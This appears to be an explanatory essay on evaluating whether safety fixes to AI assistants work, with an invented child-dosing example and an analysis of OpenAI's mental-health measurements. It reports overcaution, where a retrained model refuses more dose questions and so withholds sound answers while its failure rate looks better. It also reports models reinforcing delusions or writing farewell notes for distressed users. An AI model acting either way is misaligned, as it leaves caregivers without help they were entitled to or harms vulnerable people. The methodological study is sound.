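Suppose the company adds a standing instruction to ask for the child's weight and the medicine's strength, and the failure rate on dose questions falls from 6% to 3%. Meanwhile, the cluster grows from 20,000 conversations a week to 50,000. The instruction has halved the chance that a conversation contains a flawed answer, but the total number of flawed answers has risen from 1,200 a week to 1,500.

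An engineer deciding whether to keep the instruction should look at the rate of flawed answers, but the people responsible for the safety case need the total number. The 480 flawed answers to ordinary health questions bring that total to 1,980, nearly twice the limit of 1,000. The target rate has also fallen, because the 520 flawed answers that the safety case leaves for caregivers were 2.6% of 20,000 conversations but are about 1% of 50,000.

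Harm could still have risen or fallen, so the company should count dangerous doses separately from other flawed answers. Before the change, the assistant gave an estimated 150 answers with dangerous doses a week. If the instruction mainly prevents overdoses, perhaps one in 25 of the remaining 1,500 flawed answers is dangerous, or 60 a week. If it mainly prevents trivial faults, the share might be one in five, or 300 a week.

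Counting injured children would be better still, but the company probably can't do it. If one in 50 of the 150 dangerous answers put a child in hospital, three children a week would be admitted across all the countries the service reaches. Nobody could pick them out from the other children who arrive with a fever.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If a model does the grading, its mistakes change the apparent size of the improvement. The company's grader has a sensitivity of 90% for flawed answers and a specificity of 98%. When the true failure rate is p, the share of answers that the grader fails is

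observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The grader fails 7.3% of answers when the true failure rate is 6%, and 4.6% when it is 3%. The company has halved the true failure rate, but the rate measured by the grader has fallen by only 36%, mainly because the grader wrongly fails about 2% of answers however good the assistant becomes.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which turns the formula round:

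true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.073 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, or 6%, for the period before the change and 3% for the period after it.

When failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the company believed that its grader's specificity was 97% instead of 98%, it would correct 4.6% to 1.9% and wrongly conclude that it had met the 2.6% target. Suppose experts check the grader on 200 sound answers and find that it wrongly failed four. The 95% interval for the grader's error rate on sound answers runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, and a rate of 5.0% would make the corrected failure rate negative. With 40 mistakes on 2,000 sound answers, the interval narrows to 1.5% to 2.7%.

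The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on old and new answers. A grader might treat "How much does she weigh?" as a failure to answer, and the new assistant asks that question far more often. Experts should therefore check a sample from both periods. OpenAI found a grading mistake of this general kind while testing GPT-5.5. One of its safety scores came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and OpenAI's policies allow such translation.

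### How many conversations to review

The company also needs to review enough conversations to distinguish a real fall from chance. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number needed from each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% two-sided test, which would show a difference in one comparison out of 20 even if nothing had changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the company would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 6% to 3%, n is about 750.

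The company needs 750 conversations from each period. It reviewed 400 from before the change, so it has to go back and mark another 350 from that period. If it used only 400 from each, it would miss a true halving nearly half the time. Even 750 is enough only if reviewers mark correctly. With the grader's uncorrected results, the company would be comparing 7.3% with 4.6% and would need about 1,260 from each period. Rarer failures need much larger samples. To detect a halving of dangerous doses, from 0.75% of answers to 0.375%, the company would have to check about 6,200 answers from each period, so it should use the program that calculates doses to check them.

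A sample can show that the rate fell but be too small to show that it fell far enough. Suppose the company routes dose questions to its more careful model, and reviewers then find 15 flawed answers in 750 conversations. That is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.3%. The rate has almost certainly fallen from 6%. The estimate meets the 2.6% target, but the top of the interval does not. At 20,000 conversations a week, the best estimate is 400 flawed answers, but there could be as many as 650. If the rate stayed at 2%, the company would have to review about 2,800 conversations to bring the top of the interval below 2.6%.

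### OpenAI's sensitive-conversations programme

OpenAI's work on helping people in distress is one of the most complete public attempts by a developer to measure whether a fix worked. On 3 October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to them. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, routed some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It published its results on 27 October.

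The measurements rest on written guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies, which describe what sensitive conversations look like and what the model should and should not do in them. There are three domains:

- Psychosis and mania: this taxonomy also covers milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI left out depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.
- Self-harm and suicide: this covers direct statements and indirect signs.
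- Emotional reliance: this separates healthy use from attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of people using ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Some people belong to more than one group.

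These estimates are fragile because they measure rare events. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would roughly double the estimated share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

The company measured the improvement in three ways. It estimated how often ChatGPT's responses in live traffic fell short of the taxonomies. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared how the new model and earlier models responded to difficult conversations. Automated graders scored the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each domain. The table combines figures from the announcement and from OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card.

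| Domain | Live traffic: fall in responses below standard | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses | Automated test: compliant responses, August to October | Fall in failures on the automated test (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27.3% to 92.6% | 90% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50.7% to 97.6% | 95% |

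All three methods showed an improvement in every domain, so it is unlikely that nothing changed. But the size of the improvement varied by method. For psychosis and mania, the fall in failures ranged from 39% to 90%.

### Why the results differ

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. If the August version was better than GPT-4o, the clinicians should have found the larger improvement, but they found the smaller one in every domain. So either the August version handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o, or the choice of baseline is not the main reason the two results differ.

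The conversations also differed. Live traffic includes easy cases, while OpenAI built its automated tests around conversations in which its existing models did badly. Tests built from an old model's mistakes tend to exaggerate a new model's improvement.

Disagreement among the clinicians probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. When two of them judged the same response, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of responses at random, which would produce agreement of about 75%. If the true rate of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction.

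An agreement rate alone is weak evidence of the clinicians' reliability. If two people each approved 80% of responses at random, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI describes its clinicians' reliability as "fair" but did not publish how many responses they approved, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the agreement was due to chance.

The methods also measured different changes. For self-harm, the fall measured in live traffic followed both the new model and other safeguards, such as routing, so the new model may account for only part of it. OpenAI's addendum reports two further self-harm tests, for intent and for instructions, on which failures fell by 47% and 44%, less than the 61% given in the announcement.

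OpenAI published relative falls for live traffic but not the rates themselves. A 65% fall could mean that substandard responses went from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so readers cannot calculate how many people still receive one. Growth in the number of users probably hasn't cancelled the improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the number of users grew by an eighth and the share in distress stayed the same, a 65% fall in the rate of substandard responses would mean a 61% fall in their number.

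OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations, ran the graders and analysed the results. The clinicians who rated responses came from its own network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, some of whom had also written ideal responses for the project. OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model had produced each response. No outsider has checked the figures for live traffic, which are the most relevant to users. None of the three methods measured whether people were better off.

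### Results after October 2025

OpenAI's later reports show that a change in the test can look like a change in the model. In October, the August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on the emotional reliance test. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 68.8% for the same version. OpenAI had warned that the tests might change.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, gives GPT-5.3 Instant a score of 81.6% in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI's system card from May had given that model 92.4%. Comparing the May score with the 90.1% that GPT-5.6 Sol received in August would suggest that the newer model was slightly worse. Within the August card, the newer model scores 8.5 points higher. OpenAI says that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. The later cards also test the latest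 version of each older model, so the model may have changed as well as the test.

OpenAI has also begun to compare models in live trials, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. The results often conflict with those of its difficult tests, which the company calls offline evaluations.

| New model and domain | Compliant responses in the difficult test, old model to new | Live trial |
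|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | 94.4% to 88.3% | Slight improvement, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | 81.2% to 78.5% | Improvement, high confidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, self-harm | 96.7% to 90.1%, statistically significant | No increase in undesirable responses |

One explanation is that the tests contain the worst cases and the trials contain ordinary ones, so a model can do worse on the tests without the average user noticing. Another is that the trials are too small. OpenAI says its live measurements for GPT-5.1 had wide error bars because undesired responses are rare.

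A trial may be too small to detect a moderate increase in undesired responses. Suppose each model answers 1 million messages, of which 500 concern suicide or self-harm, and the old model gives 25 undesired responses. If the new model gave 50% more, the total would be about 38, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it gave three times as many, the total would be 75, which the company would notice. In the self-harm test, the share of noncompliant messages from GPT-5.6 Sol was three times its predecessor's (9.9% compared with 3.3%). If a trial with 1 million messages per model showed no increase, that would therefore be decent evidence that the decline in the test did not carry over in full to actual use, but it could not rule out a smaller decline. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the disparity.

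Outside researchers have found improvement and serious remaining faults. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, tested dozens of models for 14 kinds of behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

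Harmful and helpful material increasingly appeared in the same response, for example when a model told the user to seek support and then wrote the note the user had asked for. A grader that only checked for a hotline number would pass that response.

Transluce was not fully independent of the companies it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Using these patterns was probably worthwhile, since unrealistic users are a known weakness of simulations, but it let the companies influence which situations the test covered.

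*DelusionEval* (2026) tests models on real episodes in which chatbot users suffered psychological harm. Larger or newer models did not consistently show less of the behaviour linked to delusions, and longer conversations made harmful responses substantially more common. The episodes came from only 18 users, so the results may not apply widely, but they are a reason to doubt that an improvement in one company's tests extends to the longest and most troubled conversations.

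Researchers can also get different results from the same model depending on how they access it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found differences between the API, which developers use, and the chat interface, which the public uses. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but still sometimes failed. The invented company should therefore sample from the app, the API and voice mode, and report a rate for each.

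### Whether the fix caused the fall

A fall in the failure rate after a fix does not prove that the fix caused it. In the invented example, suppose the company adds the new instruction in February, as the winter fevers are ending. Fewer caregivers now ask about babies, for whom the assistant fails most often, so the rate would have fallen from 6% to 5% anyway. The company could study the effect in any of these ways:

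| Design | What the company compares | Result | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The app's failure rate in January and in March | 6% to 3%, a fall of 3 points | Anything else that changed between January and March |
| Staggered rollout with a control group | In March, accounts with the instruction and accounts still waiting for it, chosen at random | 3% against 5%, a difference of 2 points | Caregivers who use accounts in both groups |
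| Difference-in-differences | The fall in the app and the fall in voice mode, which did not get the instruction | 3 points minus 1 point, or 2 points | Different trends in the app and in voice mode |

The before-and-after study is the easiest, but here it overstates the effect by half. It's still useful when the fall is very large and sudden, because few other things could reduce a rate from 6% to 0.5% overnight.

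A staggered rollout with a control group is the most reliable of the designs, because both groups are exposed to the same seasonal effects and news. The company should randomly assign accounts rather than individual conversations, so that a returning caregiver gets the same version of the assistant. It would need about 1,500 conversations from each group to detect a difference between rates of 5% and 3%. If each account contributed three conversations and results within an account had a correlation of 0.2, it would need 40% more conversations (1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4).

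In 1,500 conversations, the control group would receive about 30 more flawed answers than it would have with the instruction. Withholding the instruction is easier to justify when the company doesn't yet know whether it helps. The company can also run its dose-checking program on both groups to catch overdoses. When the benefit is already clear, or the failures are mostly dangerous, the company should give everyone the instruction and accept weaker evidence.

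Difference-in-differences is for cases where the company cannot assign users at random. It calculates

effect = (change where the fix applied) − (change where it did not)

The method assumes that without the fix, both rates would have changed by the same number of points. The company can check whether the rates for the app and voice mode rose and fell together in the months before February, although that doesn't guarantee they would have kept doing so. The estimate is also imprecise because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 750 conversations per rate, an estimated effect of 2 points would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The company would need about 3,400 conversations per rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size.

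OpenAI's October figures allow a rough estimate of how much of each gain came from general improvement in the model. Alongside mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI tested nine other kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. The average failure rate in those nine fell by 5 percentage points between August and October, from 19.6% to 14.6%. Failures on the mental-health test fell by 65 points, so general improvement explains very little of that result. On the intent test for self-harm, failures fell by only 6 points, barely more than in the nine categories. The difference is larger in relative terms, since failures on that test fell by 47% and those in the nine categories by about a quarter. Even so, a good part of the gain on self-harm may have come from general improvement.

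OpenAI describes no control group for its published figures on live traffic, so changes in who was using ChatGPT, or for what, could explain some of the 65% to 80% reduction.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* has a simpler example of a missing control group. OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many conversations end within five minutes of any given moment, so the figure cannot show that the reminders worked. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of eligible conversations for a week.

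### Ordinary variation and regression to the mean

Failure rates vary from week to week even when the developer has not changed the model. Williams and colleagues, who used simulations to forecast misbehaviour before a release, also measured how much the live rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour varied within each of OpenAI's deployments. For the median category, rates varied more within a single deployment than between deployments. Among the most variable quarter of categories, the changes between deployments were larger.

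Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so some of this variation reflects deliberate changes. Many of the categories are also very rare, so their rates will fluctuate by chance. But a developer that compared the week before a new model with the week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the model.

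The invented company would do better to spread its 750 conversations over six weeks on each side of the change, at 125 a week, because any single week may have been unusual. Reviewing more conversations from the same week would only make the estimate for that week more precise. A chart of the weekly rates would also show whether the fall began before the instruction did.

Choosing to fix the problem with the highest measured failure rate can also create an apparent improvement. Suppose a company reviewed 400 conversations from each of 100 clusters, all with a true failure rate of 3%. It would expect 12 failures in each, but by chance the worst cluster would probably have about 21, or 5%. If the company applied an ineffective fix to that cluster and then drew a new sample, the measured rate would probably be back near 3%. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any measurement selected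 for being extreme.

To avoid mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the change, the company can draw a new sample after deciding to act but before making the change, and use that sample as the baseline. A control group also solves the problem, because its rate falls back by the same amount.

### Failures that move elsewhere

A restriction can lower the number of failures a developer measures by moving some of them to places the developer does not check. When the invented company stopped giving doses for children under two, the number of flawed answers in the cluster should have fallen from 1,200 a week to 300. But suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 affected caregivers reworded the question as one about teething or fever. The restriction might miss these questions, and the next traffic analysis might sort them into other clusters. At a failure rate of 15%, they would produce another 300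 flawed answers. The company would then report a fall of three-quarters when the true number had only halved, to 600.

The company can find these conversations by applying its written definition of the use to all health conversations, not only those in the cluster. Software could also count the accounts that asked another question about medicine within a day of being refused a dose. A sudden rise in a neighbouring cluster would also be a warning.

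The failure rate can mislead in a similar way, because it can fall without any answers improving. Excluding children under two lowers the rate for the doses the assistant still gives from 6% to 2.1%, but the rate for older children was already 2.1%. The company should compare each age group's failure rate before and after the restriction.

The effect on caregivers who leave for another service is the hardest to measure. The company could run its test questions on a few popular rival services and ask a sample of refused caregivers what they did next. If 2,000 refused caregivers turned to a chatbot that gave flawed answers 30% of the time, they would receive 600 flawed answers a week, and the restriction would have prevented 300 flawed answers a week instead of 900. Caregivers who reply may differ from those who don't, so the estimate can only be rough.

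### Refusals that look like safety

The number of flawed answers also falls when the assistant refuses more often. Suppose a retrained model reduces flawed answers from 6% to 3% but now refuses 17% of dose questions. Sound answers would fall from 94% to 80%. At 20,000 conversations a week, the company would prevent 600 flawed answers a week and lose 2,800 sound ones. If it reported only the failure rate, the change would look like a straightforward success.

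The company should therefore report the share of caregivers who received a usable answer alongside the share who received a flawed one. It can check both in the same reviewed conversations with little extra work. OpenAI's October report had no comparable figure, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT also became more likely to give a hotline number to someone who only wanted to talk about a bad day. OpenAI does address both kinds of error in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. It says the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.
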